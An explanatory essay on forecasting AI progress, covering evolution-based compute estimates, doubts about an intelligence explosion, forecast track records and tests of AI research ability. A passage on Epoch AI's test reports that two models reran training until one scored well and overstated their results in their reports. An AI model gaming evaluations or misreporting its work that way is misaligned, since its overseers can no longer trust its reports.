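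Companies also worry about who will pay when an agent makes a mistake. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. Andrew Forde, who heads AI research at KPMG Canada, told him that people trust a bridge because an engineer has approved the drawings and inspectors check the structure, but that AI has no equivalent yet. This gives companies a reason to keep a person in charge of important decisions, even if that slows the work.

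Laws can require the same thing. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Finally, developers can decide to wait. In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did. But individual companies sometimes delay releasing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of work to test it and make it safer.

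Natural selection cannot postpone a beneficial change like this. But a few months is short compared with the years developers have spent on these systems, and OpenAI had already built the model by then. One company's delay also does little to postpone intelligent systems in general unless its competitors wait too.

### Demand without a method

Even rich and determined developers can lack a method that works. The American government began funding research on machine translation in the 1950s, when there were many Russian documents to translate. In 1966 an official committee found that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding collapsed. Translation remained just as useful, but good automatic translation took several more decades and very different methods.

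Scientist AI is a present-day example. Its designers want to separate facts from claims in the training data and have listed what a program for doing this must achieve, but they have not yet supplied the program.

Demand for intelligent systems can lead investors to fund more attempts to build them. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one such system. But if every attempt relied on a method that couldn't work, the chance would stay at zero regardless of funding.

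The attempts are also less independent than they look, because developers copy one another. Copying spreads a good method quickly, but it leaves fewer people trying anything else. If a hundred companies all train large transformers on similar text, their work may be closer to one attempt than to a hundred.

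## What can the usefulness of intelligence tell AI forecasters?

Demand for intelligent machines means that people will try to build them, but not that they will succeed. Some forecasters have looked to evolution for evidence that success is possible, and for an estimate of how much computation it might take.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec compared AI to flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly, and brains show that physical things can be intelligent. He argued that since evolution had produced several intelligent animals without foresight, engineers should be very confident of doing the same. Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we can probably build human-level AI before long.

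Shulman and Bostrom divide this argument into two versions. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

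The usefulness of intelligence matters most to premise 4, because people tend to solve problems that are within reach and highly rewarding. One objection to premise 2 is that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

Premise 3 needs its own evidence, because a task that is manageable with a planet full of animals and a billion years might not be manageable with a research budget. A forecaster could cite engineers' skill at finding clever shortcuts. But Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough faith in engineers would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that had been extremely hard for evolution.

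The other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps premises 1 and 2 but adds that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant part of evolution. Simulated evolution should then produce human-level intelligence, even if nobody understands how intelligence works. Unlike premise 3, the claim about computer speed can be checked with arithmetic.

### How much computation did evolution use?

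Shulman and Bostrom count only the work of nervous systems, arguing that engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They start with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and assume each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly. That makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵.

A computer that simulated a billion years of evolution in a single year would have to run 10⁹ times as fast as nature. The speed it needs is therefore

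10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (operations per second to simulate one neuron).

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Multiplying the speed by the number of seconds in a year (about 3 × 10⁷) gives the total number of operations.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Speed needed (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
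| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron simulated in many separate parts | about 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a mistake, because 10³¹ would be enough only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting the bottom to 10³⁴ strengthens their conclusion that a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

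In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations in total. She called this the evolution anchor and gave it only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations, although the leading companies don't publish exact figures. Even by Cotra's estimate, evolution used at least ten trillion times as many.

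The gap is smaller if engineers need to repeat only the last part of the process. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each. At one operation per neuron per second, 6 million years of human evolution would come to about 2 × 10³² operations. That is still at least 20,000 times as many as the largest training runs use, and the engineers would have to start with something like an ape.

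### An upper bound, not an estimate

These figures are best read as an upper bound. If rerunning evolution would work, building human-level AI needs no more computation than evolution used, and a more efficient method may need far less.

Natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also had to keep improving immune systems as parasites evolved. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring, and the effects of one mutation were not used to predict those of similar ones. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies and give simulated animals a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought the efficiency gain might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, and saw no good way to narrow this down.

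Language models have since learned to do research mathematics using less than a ten-trillionth of evolution's computation, so the savings can be enormous for some abilities. But the models learned from text written by people, so they started with some of the results of human evolution and culture. Every developer can use this help, so it doesn't weaken the case that AI can be built with far less computation than evolution used. It does mean we can't infer from the comparison how efficiently gradient descent would produce intelligence in a world without people.

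The upper bound has a weakness too, because it assumes premise 2, that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. If only one living planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, someone relying on simulated evolution should expect to simulate about a million planets, which would take a million times as much computation.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks forecasters have been wrong to compare AI training with evolution rather than with a person's lifetime of learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he likens the genome to a program that specifies how the brain learns. Evolution used a vast amount of computation to find that program. Byrnes expects people to write the corresponding program themselves, as they have written most learning algorithms, so they would only have to match the computation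 of one brain during one life.

Cotra also estimated this. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to learn what an adult knows, the total is 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs passed that figure years ago. If Byrnes is right, developers have had enough computation for some time but lack the right algorithm.

The history of language models only partly fits his view. People designed the transformer and chose gradient descent, but training produced in-context learning without anyone programming it, much as evolution produced ways for animals to learn. Developers therefore seem to be somewhere between writing the learning program by hand and searching for it blindly. This leaves a very wide range, since the two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

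Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects to a different argument from evolution. Some writers expect AI to improve suddenly because human abilities did, after hundreds of millions of years of slow change in brains. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope replies that the human leap had a special cause. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its genes pass on almost none of it. When humans began to teach each other on a large scale, knowledge could build up for the first time. AI developers never had this problem, because they can train each new model on humanity's stored knowledge.

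Pope's explanation depends on the cultural account of human intelligence, which is plausible but not certain. If he is right, the human leap is no reason to expect a similar one in AI, although AI could still leap ahead for some other reason. The most widely discussed possibility is that AI systems will take over AI research.

### Doubts about runaway growth

Intelligence is useful for designing machines, including intelligent ones. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

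Growth would have to be very fast to count as an explosion. At 2 per cent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months and heads towards infinity after 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A well-known 1960 model, based on world population growth until then, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

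He also argues that research gets harder as it goes on, because people make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, no improvement to the rest can make it more than ten times as fast.

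But chips kept improving at much the same rate throughout those years because companies put far more money and people into the work. Progress depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. If AI systems did the research, each improvement in AI would add to that effort.

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do in a month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second will take 9 months and the third about 7, so progress will speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If every doubling needs three times as much research, the second will take 18 months and the third 27.

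Thorstad's examples show that research usually gets harder, but not which of these cases AI research resembles. Ho and Whitfill, who work with the research group Epoch AI, argue that both sides of this debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. The blog post *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* suggests that AI may contribute to AI research in overlapping waves. By the time the gains from one kind of work level off, the models have become good enough to help with another. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is closer to Thorstad's view. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents improved a model's training, but mostly through minor changes such as adjusting a few constants.

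Thorstad's doubts are strongest against the claim that growth will continue through many doublings. They are much weaker against the claim that developers will reach human-level AI, which might take only a few more years of ordinary progress.

### How forecasts have fared

Many people have made precise predictions about AI, and some can now be checked. In October 2026, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18.

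| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can do with 80 per cent reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
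| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

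Todd gives several reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 per cent, because both are doublings, so a low score can become a high one surprisingly soon. Finally, he had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

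Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same group's forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low. These forecasters were looking only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting over longer periods. Todd also notes that he and most others rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

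Almost everyone making these forecasts knew that an AI mathematician or programmer would be valuable. They disagreed about how fast the technology would improve, and they couldn't tell from its usefulness who was right. Todd's errors came from how he read the trend.

### Can AI do AI research?

Two tests from October 2026 seem to support opposite answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight new research problems on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious instructions. The tested model described an experiment, a separate AI system coded and ran it, and the tested model then decided what to try next. The tested model could use a single powerful chip for 40 hours.

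Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same problems to 24 human experts, who had the same coding system and limits, and kept the best human attempt at each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as these attempts, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to get an equally good result. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

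The same experiment also measured the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them. This quality doubled about every 14.6 months, and its growth did not speed up. The two measures may differ because improvements become harder to find late in an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours raising a score by a few per cent, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score many hours earlier.

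In the other test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training language models. The models had to come up with an idea, write the code, and run and interpret the experiments. Epoch compared the models' results with those of a training method that people had recently published and the models had never seen.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
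|---|---|---|
| Task | Get the best score on a set problem | Invent a training method |
| Who writes the code | A separate AI system | The model itself |
| Computing time | 40 hours on one chip | 3,000 chip-hours |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts | 15 per cent of the human method's gain |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the only real improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both it and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

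The results are compatible because the tests leave different parts of research to the model. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen a worthwhile problem and a way to score it, feedback comes quickly, and another system does the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks that are easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction between tasks with an obvious test of success, where agents have made progress, and open-ended research. The gap also appears outside AI research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models given tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard it expects of its employees.

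The difference matters for any forecast of an intelligence explosion, because each part of research that AI cannot do is a possible bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than 60 tasks involved in AI research and rates how far AI can automate each one. A forecaster who looks at only one of these tasks can easily be misled. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the trend will continue and that their eight problems represent research at the leading companies. The experiment does not show whether its fast trend or its slow one is the better guide to progress across the field.

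### Effort and direction

The usefulness of an ability is a fairly good guide to how hard and how early people will work on it. Programming is an example. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers expected AI to take over engineering tasks before it could generate ideas, and predicted that coding assistants would become independent agents. This is roughly what happened. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) suggests this is because AI companies care most about automating their own research. Better programming agents help them build everything else. But code is also easy to test automatically, so demand was probably not the only cause.

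The usefulness of an ability is a poor guide to when AI will acquire it. A machine that could prove great theorems would have been just as valuable in 1996 as in 2026, so its value cannot explain why it arrived in one year and not the other. To explain the timing, we have to look at things that changed, such as computing power, data and methods.

Forecasters also can't infer much about how AI will be built from the fact that intelligence is useful. Birds were good evidence that flight was possible, but the aeroplanes that followed had propellers and rigid wings. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom examined at length whether simulated evolution could produce human-level AI. Companies instead trained transformers by gradient descent on human writing, which nobody could have predicted from the usefulness of intelligence.

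A forecaster also cannot tell from a system's usefulness what it will try to achieve. Epoch AI wanted its models to invent a better training method, and an honest report would have been more useful to it than an inflated one. The models pursued higher scores anyway, presumably because their training had rewarded this.

The same is true of how much a system will do without asking. Customers may want an agent that books a trip by itself but not one that can move all their savings. How much the system does alone depends on how much time that would save, but also on who pays for mistakes, what the law requires and how reliable the system is.

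### Combining usefulness with a trend

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know when AI will be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, a software task that takes a skilled person a 40-hour week. METR's measure reached 3 hours in April 2026. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, which seemed on track in October. That would mean a doubling time of about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings, or about 30 months at that rate, so the trend would reach 40 hours in October 2028.

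The forecaster shouldn't bring this date forward just because such a system would be extremely useful. Companies have known that for years, and the money they spent as a result helped produce the trend, so adjusting the date for usefulness would count the same evidence twice.

Usefulness does help forecasters judge whether the trend will last. An eight-month doubling time probably depends on companies spending more each year. Companies are unlikely to lose interest suddenly, because week-long programming tasks are worth a lot to them and to their paying customers. If the measure were skill at an obscure board game, the trend could end as soon as the researchers moved on.

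The forecaster can then allow for other speeds. The probabilities here are invented:

| Doubling time | Probability | 40 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, because AI speeds up AI research | 20 per cent | July 2027 |
| 8 months, as in 2026 | 55 per cent | October 2028 |
| 14 months, because of bottlenecks or lower spending | 25 per cent | August 2030 |

On these figures there is a 75 per cent chance of reaching the mark by the end of 2028. If spending fell sharply, the forecaster should move some probability to the bottom row. Evidence that AI could invent training methods as good as people's would be a reason to move some to the top row.

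The forecast also depends on being able to measure progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A test of week-long tasks needs many such tasks, and people who can spend a week on each. By 2028 the forecaster might struggle to tell whether the prediction had come true.
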